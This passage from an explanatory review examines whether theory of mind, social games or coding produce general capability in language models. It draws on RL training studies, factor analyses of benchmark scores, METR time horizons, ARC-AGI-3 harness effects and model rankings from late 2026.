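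The experiment shows that theory of mind and language understanding depend on some of the same basic mechanisms, but not that either ability produces the other. Someone who breaks their glasses will be worse at both reading and recognising faces, but they don't read by recognising faces. The size of the damage is uncertain because Wu and colleagues tried several versions of each change and reported the one that harmed theory of mind most.

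*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) presents evidence that language models' theory of mind is functionally integrated with their pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. This would make sense if models acquired both abilities from the same text. People rarely write "I am hinting that you should leave", so when a host says "It's getting late", a model has to infer the host's intention to predict what the guest says next.

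### Training one model on three tests

If theory of mind were a bridge domain, training a model in it should at least help with unfamiliar theory-of-mind tests. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

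The training questions came from three tests. Hi-ToM uses stories that a program generates from templates, in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. FANToM uses conversations that characters join and leave, so some miss part of what others say. ExploreToM uses stories that its makers designed to be difficult for language models. Sarangi and Salam trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of the tests, using 900 questions from each test in the combination.

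They then tested every copy on all three tests and on two tasks that none of the copies had practised. One was OpenToM, which has longer stories written by a language model. The other used FANToM's conversations but asked for a list, such as everyone who knew a certain fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
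| Nothing (reasoning before answering) | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 71.7 | 93.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

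Training on a test greatly improved performance on that test but on hardly anything else. Scores on OpenToM stayed between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Sarangi and Salam used about 600 OpenToM questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Training on all three tests, which should have encouraged a more general method, did not help either.

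The result for the FANToM lists is even more discouraging. The copy trained on FANToM had practised with the same kind of conversation and scored 91.5% on questions with two possible answers. But it scored 40.9% when it had to list the characters who knew a particular fact, slightly below the untrained model. If it had learned to work out what each character knew, it should have been better at the lists too.

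The low starting score on FANToM also probably exaggerates the improvement. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so a score of 27% means the untrained model often either chose the wrong answer systematically or failed to give one the program could read. Some of the gain may have come from learning what sort of answer the test required.

### When four beliefs are easier than one

Sarangi and Salam found the clearest sign of pattern-matching when they separated Hi-ToM's questions by order. The untrained model did best on questions about one person's belief, as we would expect, but training reversed this pattern.

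| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First-order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First- to third-order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The copy trained on first- to third-order questions did best on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. The copy trained only on fourth-order questions got much worse at first-order ones, even though someone who can work out what Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks should easily work out what Ella thinks.

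A model could produce this pattern with a simple rule, always choosing the place where the object was when the first person left. In one story of this kind, Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first, and the others move the tomato about before leaving one by one. Gracie knows that Ella left early, so the correct answer to the long question is "the red envelope", which is also the answer the rule gives.

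In a simple story with five people, a question that names four of them at random will include the first person to leave four times out of five, compared with one time in five for a question that names one person. The rule would therefore score about 80% on fourth-order questions and 20% on first-order ones, or a little more if the object sometimes stays put. The copy trained only on fourth-order questions scored 85.8% on fourth-order questions and 35.0% on first-order ones. Nobody has shown that it used this rule, but a rule like it would explain how a question with more names could be easier.

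### A more successful attempt

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had better results from similar training in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM's program and from ExploreToM. The standard 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi, a test not included in its training. A version designed for longer texts improved from 54.9% to 81.1%.

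Differences between the stories help reconcile the two studies. ToMi's stories also come from a program that moves people in and out of rooms and objects in and out of containers, so improvement on ToMi is near transfer. OpenToM's stories look quite different, and its questions often require a further step, such as working out whether someone thinks a container has become fuller.

The Hi-ToM scores are another reason to doubt that the training produced a broad understanding of minds. After training, Lu and colleagues' standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.3%, while the four much more recent models that You and colleagues tested averaged only 73.3% when they reasoned before answering. The smaller model had probably learned Hi-ToM's conventions, some of which are odd. You and colleagues found that 138 of its 600 questions had two official answers, depending on which version of the prompt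 a model received.

The smallest models' explanations also suggest that they use shortcuts. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were 88% shorter, and its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model answered the tomato question correctly after copying the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions. Models trained to imitate correct answers without any reasoning did about as well as those trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests do not seem to require explicit reasoning about beliefs.

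The larger models wrote out what each character had seen. Lu and colleagues tested whether this reasoning was useful by giving it to GPT-4o-mini, which had answered only 30.5% of fourth-order questions correctly. With the reasoning from the long-text version, it got 91.8%. When they removed the final sentence, which often contained the answer, it still got 77.3%. This is some evidence that larger models learn a real method, although earlier sentences may also have revealed the answer.

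### Mathematics after theory-of-mind training

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the training improved a skill that wasn't social. They gave the models 1,319 school mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning, and all five did slightly worse afterwards. The standard 7-billion-parameter model went from 92.0% to 91.6%, a drop that could be chance, and its high starting score left little room for improvement anyway. But the smallest model had plenty of room to improve, and it fell from 48.0% to 45.5%.

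This is the most direct evidence here on whether theory of mind is a bridge domain for language models, and it shows no benefit. But the training was narrow and probably taught shortcuts, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model would gain from a theory of mind that worked in many situations. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Sarangi and Salam trained a model with more than about 7 billion parameters. A larger model might learn a more general method from the same questions.

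Imitation, or fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, was much more harmful and reduced mathematics scores almost to zero. The models had probably learned to answer immediately in a word or two, which works for "Where is the tomato?" but not for a problem that takes several steps.

### Competition between agents

Another proposal is that agents become generally capable by interacting with other agents, without being taught about beliefs. This is Humphrey's idea that social life made primates intelligent, applied to machines. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested it with teams of simulated agents playing hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a reward when the seekers couldn't see any of them, and the seekers earned one when they could see at least one hider.

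Over hundreds of millions of games, each side learned to counter the other's tactics. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Nobody rewarded the agents for using tools. They learned to use them because competition kept producing new problems, much as in Humphrey's ratchet.

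Baker and colleagues then retrained the agents on five new tasks, including counting objects, locking a box and returning to the starting point, and arranging boxes to match a plan. They compared these agents with agents that had no earlier training and with agents previously trained to explore unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents had a modest advantage on three tasks and no overall advantage on the other two. All five tasks used the same simulated world as hide-and-seek, so even the successes showed transfer only to fairly similar tasks. The agents also never took a test of theory of mind, and they may have responded to their opponents' movements without representing their beliefs.

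In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2023), Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that AI systems have become so good at learning from data that progress will increasingly depend on finding new data worth learning from. Societies generate such data through rivalry, cooperation, teaching and culture. An agent can stop learning once it has mastered its surroundings, unless they include rivals and partners who keep changing and so always give it something new to learn.

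This is a plausible account of how training could continue after a model has learned from most available text. But new problems are not necessarily varied, as AlphaZero's games against itself showed. The argument also doesn't give theory of mind a special role, since agents could benefit from one another's inventions just by copying them.

Researchers have since tried the idea with language models. Training on Liu and colleagues' poker and negotiation games appeared to improve the models' mathematics, but the habit that transferred best was checking the possible cases one by one. *MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a game that depends more on understanding people, a murder mystery in which each model played a character, questioned the others, looked for clues and voted on who was guilty. The murderer won by not being voted guilty. Training rewarded every action by a successful player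 and penalized every action by an unsuccessful one.

Cai and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mysteries and report gains of about 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points in mathematics and following instructions. Factual knowledge improved less. More complicated mysteries produced larger gains in mathematics than simple ones, as we would expect if the social reasoning itself were helping.

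But complicated mysteries also contain more clues and require longer chains of ordinary deduction. All the methods compared used the same murder mysteries, so the comparison can't show whether a puzzle with no other players would have worked as well. The other methods' models did worse at mathematics than Cai and colleagues' models, so playing a social game was not enough by itself. Random rewards raised an earlier Qwen mathematics model's score by 21 points, so a gain of about three points is hard to interpret.

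None of these studies shows that theory of mind causes broad gains in machines. A better test would train two models, each on a different version of the same mystery. In one version, the witnesses could lie or be mistaken, so the model would have to work out what each of them knew. In the other, the same facts would come from reliable documents, and the deductions would be equally long. If the model trained with witnesses improved more on unrelated tasks, reasoning about other minds would be a likely cause.

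## Patterns of ability across finished models

Researchers can also give many finished models the same tests and see which scores correlate, as Spearman did with pupils' marks. This works even for commercial models whose developers keep their methods secret, and it covers far more abilities than any single experiment. But it doesn't show how the models acquired those abilities.

### Factor analysis by hand

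Suppose five models take tests in three subjects, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Model | French | Chemistry | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | 32 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 32 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 62 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 52 |
| E | 75 | 80 | 72 |

Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. The correlation is 0.77 between French and chemistry, 0.79 between French and programming, and 0.76 between chemistry and programming. Factor analysis looks for a smaller number of dimensions that could produce these correlations. The simplest version has a single general factor:

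score = λ × general factor + a part peculiar to that test

Here λ is the test's loading, which measures how closely scores on it follow the factor, and everything is in standard units. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With three tests, we can work out the loading for French directly:

λ = √(0.77 × 0.79 / 0.76) = 0.89

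Squaring this gives 0.80, so the general factor accounts for 80% of the variation in French. The same method gives 74% for chemistry and 78% for programming. Real studies use more tests and use a program to find the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. If one factor fits badly, researchers add others.

These scores could arise without any transfer. Suppose that developers trained model A on one trillion tokens in each subject, B on two trillion, and so on up to five trillion for E, and that French text taught the models only French. The general factor would then be the amount of training. If someone gave model A another four trillion tokens of French, its French would improve but its chemistry would not. Larger models usually get more data in every domain, so we should expect a general factor whether or not skills transfer.

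### One factor or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation: comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning, such as mathematics problems; and language modelling, or predicting ordinary text.

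Pretraining teaches language modelling directly, so we might expect models that were good at it to reason well too. But the correlation between the two factors was only 0.22, and with so few models it could have been zero. A likely reason is that eight of the models had further training in following instructions. Such training had a correlation of 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling, since a model trained to answer questions becomes worse at continuing ordinary text. The standard formula for holding a third variable fixed gives

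(0.22 + 0.50 × 0.44) / √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.44²)) = 0.57

Among models with the same kind of training, those that predicted text better were probably also better at reasoning. This estimate is rough because the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Larger models also did better on all three factors, so size may explain part of the link.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers a much larger sample of 591 models, scored on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and common sense. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, and a set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on it, at 0.96. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge.

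Several features of the study probably made the general factor look stronger. Some of the tests had thousands of questions, which makes scores very reliable. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and people's scores also correlate more highly, at 0.55 to 0.60, when all the tests are verbal. Many public models are modified copies of other models. Ilić and Gignac removed the most closely related ones, partly by comparing models' names, but some related models may have remained.

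Two skills can be strongly correlated across models even if learning one does not improve the other. In the same study, scores on law, ethics and philosophy had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on medicine and health. Studying international law is very unlikely to have taught the models genetics. The models that knew more about one field had presumably read more about both, or retained more of what they read.

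The correlation between the number of parameters and the general factor was 0.54, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) estimates that the number of parameters explains 25% of the variation in the factor. The amount and quality of training data, which a parameter count does not measure, could explain much of the rest.

Whether a study finds one factor or three may depend mostly on which models and tests it uses. *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists spent decades making their tests cover most aspects of human intelligence. Nobody has done the same for AI, which may also need different tests.

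### General capability and "Claudiness"

The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of capability. In 2025, its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the scores behind the index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, including science questions, programming and competition mathematics.

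A much weaker component, barely distinguishable from noise, was higher in models that were good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training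 data may be stronger evidence, though that data could also improve other abilities.

In a later comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One might expect a bigger difference if abilities were largely separate. However, Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing GPT-4 with a model from 2026 would make nearly any two benchmarks correlate, just as comparing toddlers with adults would make shoe size correlate with vocabulary.

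The choice of models also makes narrow skill look rarer than it is. The principal component analysis included only models with at least eight benchmark scores, which excludes systems like AlphaZero that excel at board games and do nothing else. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own domain.

A single index also does not show how much ability changes when the score changes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

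### Ten abilities, one of them at zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and scores each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
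| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 received full marks in reading, writing and mathematics, but could not retain anything new from one day to the next. It also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, on visual reasoning, and on a card-sorting test in which the player works out an unstated rule from feedback.

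Theory of mind was worth 2 of the 10 points for reasoning. In one question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy crisps and walks to the till, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. On theory of mind, GPT-4 got no points and GPT-5 got both. GPT-4 had passed most of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, so its score is surprising and suggests that these results depend a lot on which questions researchers use and how they mark them. If GPT-5's result is right, a model can have good theory of mind and excellent language and still lack several abilities that most adults have.

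The total depends on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory would still get nine points for speed, although without memory it may hardly count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one score near zero greatly lowers the result. On working memory, GPT-5 scored 100% for text, 50% for combining senses, 25% for vision and 0% for sound. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44%, but the geometric mean is 1.9%, after an adjustment that keeps it from being exactly zero.

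The better method depends on the purpose. An average suits someone who wants to know how many tasks a model can do. A geometric mean is better for a job that needs all the abilities at once, such as running an office, where even a brilliant assistant would cause problems by forgetting every conversation overnight.

### How long a task a model can manage

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person would need, then, leaving out a correction for guessing,

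probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 35% of tasks that take a person 200 minutes, and 65% of those that take 50 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, competition mathematics and science questions. When they had to use a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons in both groups were growing at a similar rate, and at one doubling every four months, a fifty-fold gap put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about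 every 20 months.

These estimates are noisy. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score for each model and had to assume a value for β. Some of the difficulty with computers was also quite specific. On one benchmark, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, though that may not explain the poor results on the web-browsing benchmark. None of the benchmarks covered much of what nurses or managers do.

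METR still calls AI abilities "jagged" in its later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. This unevenness is consistent with both worlds that Epoch AI describes, since even one general ability could produce uneven results if some tasks also required good vision or fine motor control.

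### Excellent mathematics, clumsier games

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, by working out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

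The contrast is less striking once one knows how the games are scored. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level has a score of

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that solved every level but took 26% more actions than that player would score about 63%. People can solve every game, but most of them would not score 100% by this formula either. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

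Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With another harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly at the games. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. Part of the apparent weakness at unfamiliar games was therefore due to poor memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues had also found.

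A harness can also supply the skill itself. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Astra's harness was not built for particular games, so its results are better evidence of general skill.

### The leaders in November 2026

By November 2026, developers had released several newer models, and which one ranked first depended on the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows a Google model leading overall and Claude leading at building web pages. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's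 GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology.

| Test | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Arena, overall preference | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 |
| Arena, building web pages | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1824 |
| GDPx, professional tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | First overall |

Each row of this table has its own scale, so only the model names can be compared between rows, not the scores. The differences between models are also smaller than their ranks suggest. Fable 5.2 came seventh in overall preference with a rating of 1503, 24 points below Gemini 4 Carbon. By the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means people would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon's answer about 53% of the time.

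Scores were more widely spread on an earlier set of practical tests in finance, software and other fields. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. Astra, which was near-perfect on the hardest mathematics problems, came third on these tests of ordinary professional work.

### Is text to blame for the gaps?

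If models learn mostly from text, their weakest abilities should be those that people seldom write about. Some evidence fits this prediction. GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and mathematics but zero for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm and finding a path through a picture of a maze. People rarely describe these skills in enough detail for a reader to learn them. Driving, which also depends heavily on judgements that drivers make without words, was the slowest of METR's domains to improve.

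Other gaps have little to do with what people write down. GPT-5 could not form lasting memories because its parameters stayed fixed after training, and more text about remembering would not change that. Models also invent facts in subjects that text covers thoroughly. Programming is the clearest exception. Models have an enormous amount of code to learn from, and programs can check the results automatically, yet Kan and colleagues judge GPT-6.2 Astra, their overall leader, to be bad at software engineering.

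Some abilities that lagged in 2025 have also improved quickly. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer. METR's comparison used an older version of the test, so the scores are not directly comparable. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts in a factory is much more predictable than tidying a stranger's kitchen, but it is physical work that text describes poorly.

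Text therefore seems to have determined which abilities came early, while later progress has depended more on where developers put their effort. Computer use may have lagged partly because developers lacked recordings of people using computers, which they can pay for.

### Coding as a route through AI research

In controlled experiments, training on code sometimes helped with mathematics and other structured tasks. Skill at programming could also lead to general competence by giving a model access to AI development, because people build AI systems by writing programs. A model that programs well can set up experiments, find errors in training software and build new tests. If this helps its developers train a successor sooner, and the successor is better at biology, programming has led to broader ability across two generations of models, even though the first model did not itself improve at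 biology.

This route, which chess doesn't offer, would work even if skill at coding didn't transfer to any other skill. Besides writing code, it requires choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting the results.

Developers say this has begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

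Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making progress much faster. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Development would be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly, and more if people had to check what it had done. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of development. Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to make progress self-sustaining.

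The share could still keep rising, and a small acceleration in each generation could add up, but the successor's breadth would still come from what its developers trained it on. If Epoch AI's contingent world is the real one, faster research would let developers work through more domains in a year, but they would still have to work on each one separately.

### What secret training data hide

Claude Opus 5 shows how hard it is to tell general improvement from practice on similar tasks. In July 2026 it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games.

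Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on a particular kind of game, but his test can't identify the data Anthropic used. The company hasn't explained the improvement, and better reasoning and targeted practice may both have contributed.

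When a model is good at law, chemistry and programming, outsiders can't tell whether one skill helped the others or whether its developers bought data for all three. This problem affects every strong score in this section. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results follow the general component. However, nobody outside a company knows what would be unusual for its models, because a test that looks strange to a person may resemble thousands of exercises the model has already done.

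Finished models can provide better evidence that one skill does not bring another with it than that it does. GPT-5 got full marks for language and theory of mind but lacked visual reasoning and lasting memory, so the first two skills did not bring the others with them, whatever its training data contained. To show that one skill produced another, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, leave one domain out of the later training of one version, and publish both versions' scores on tests of the other domains.
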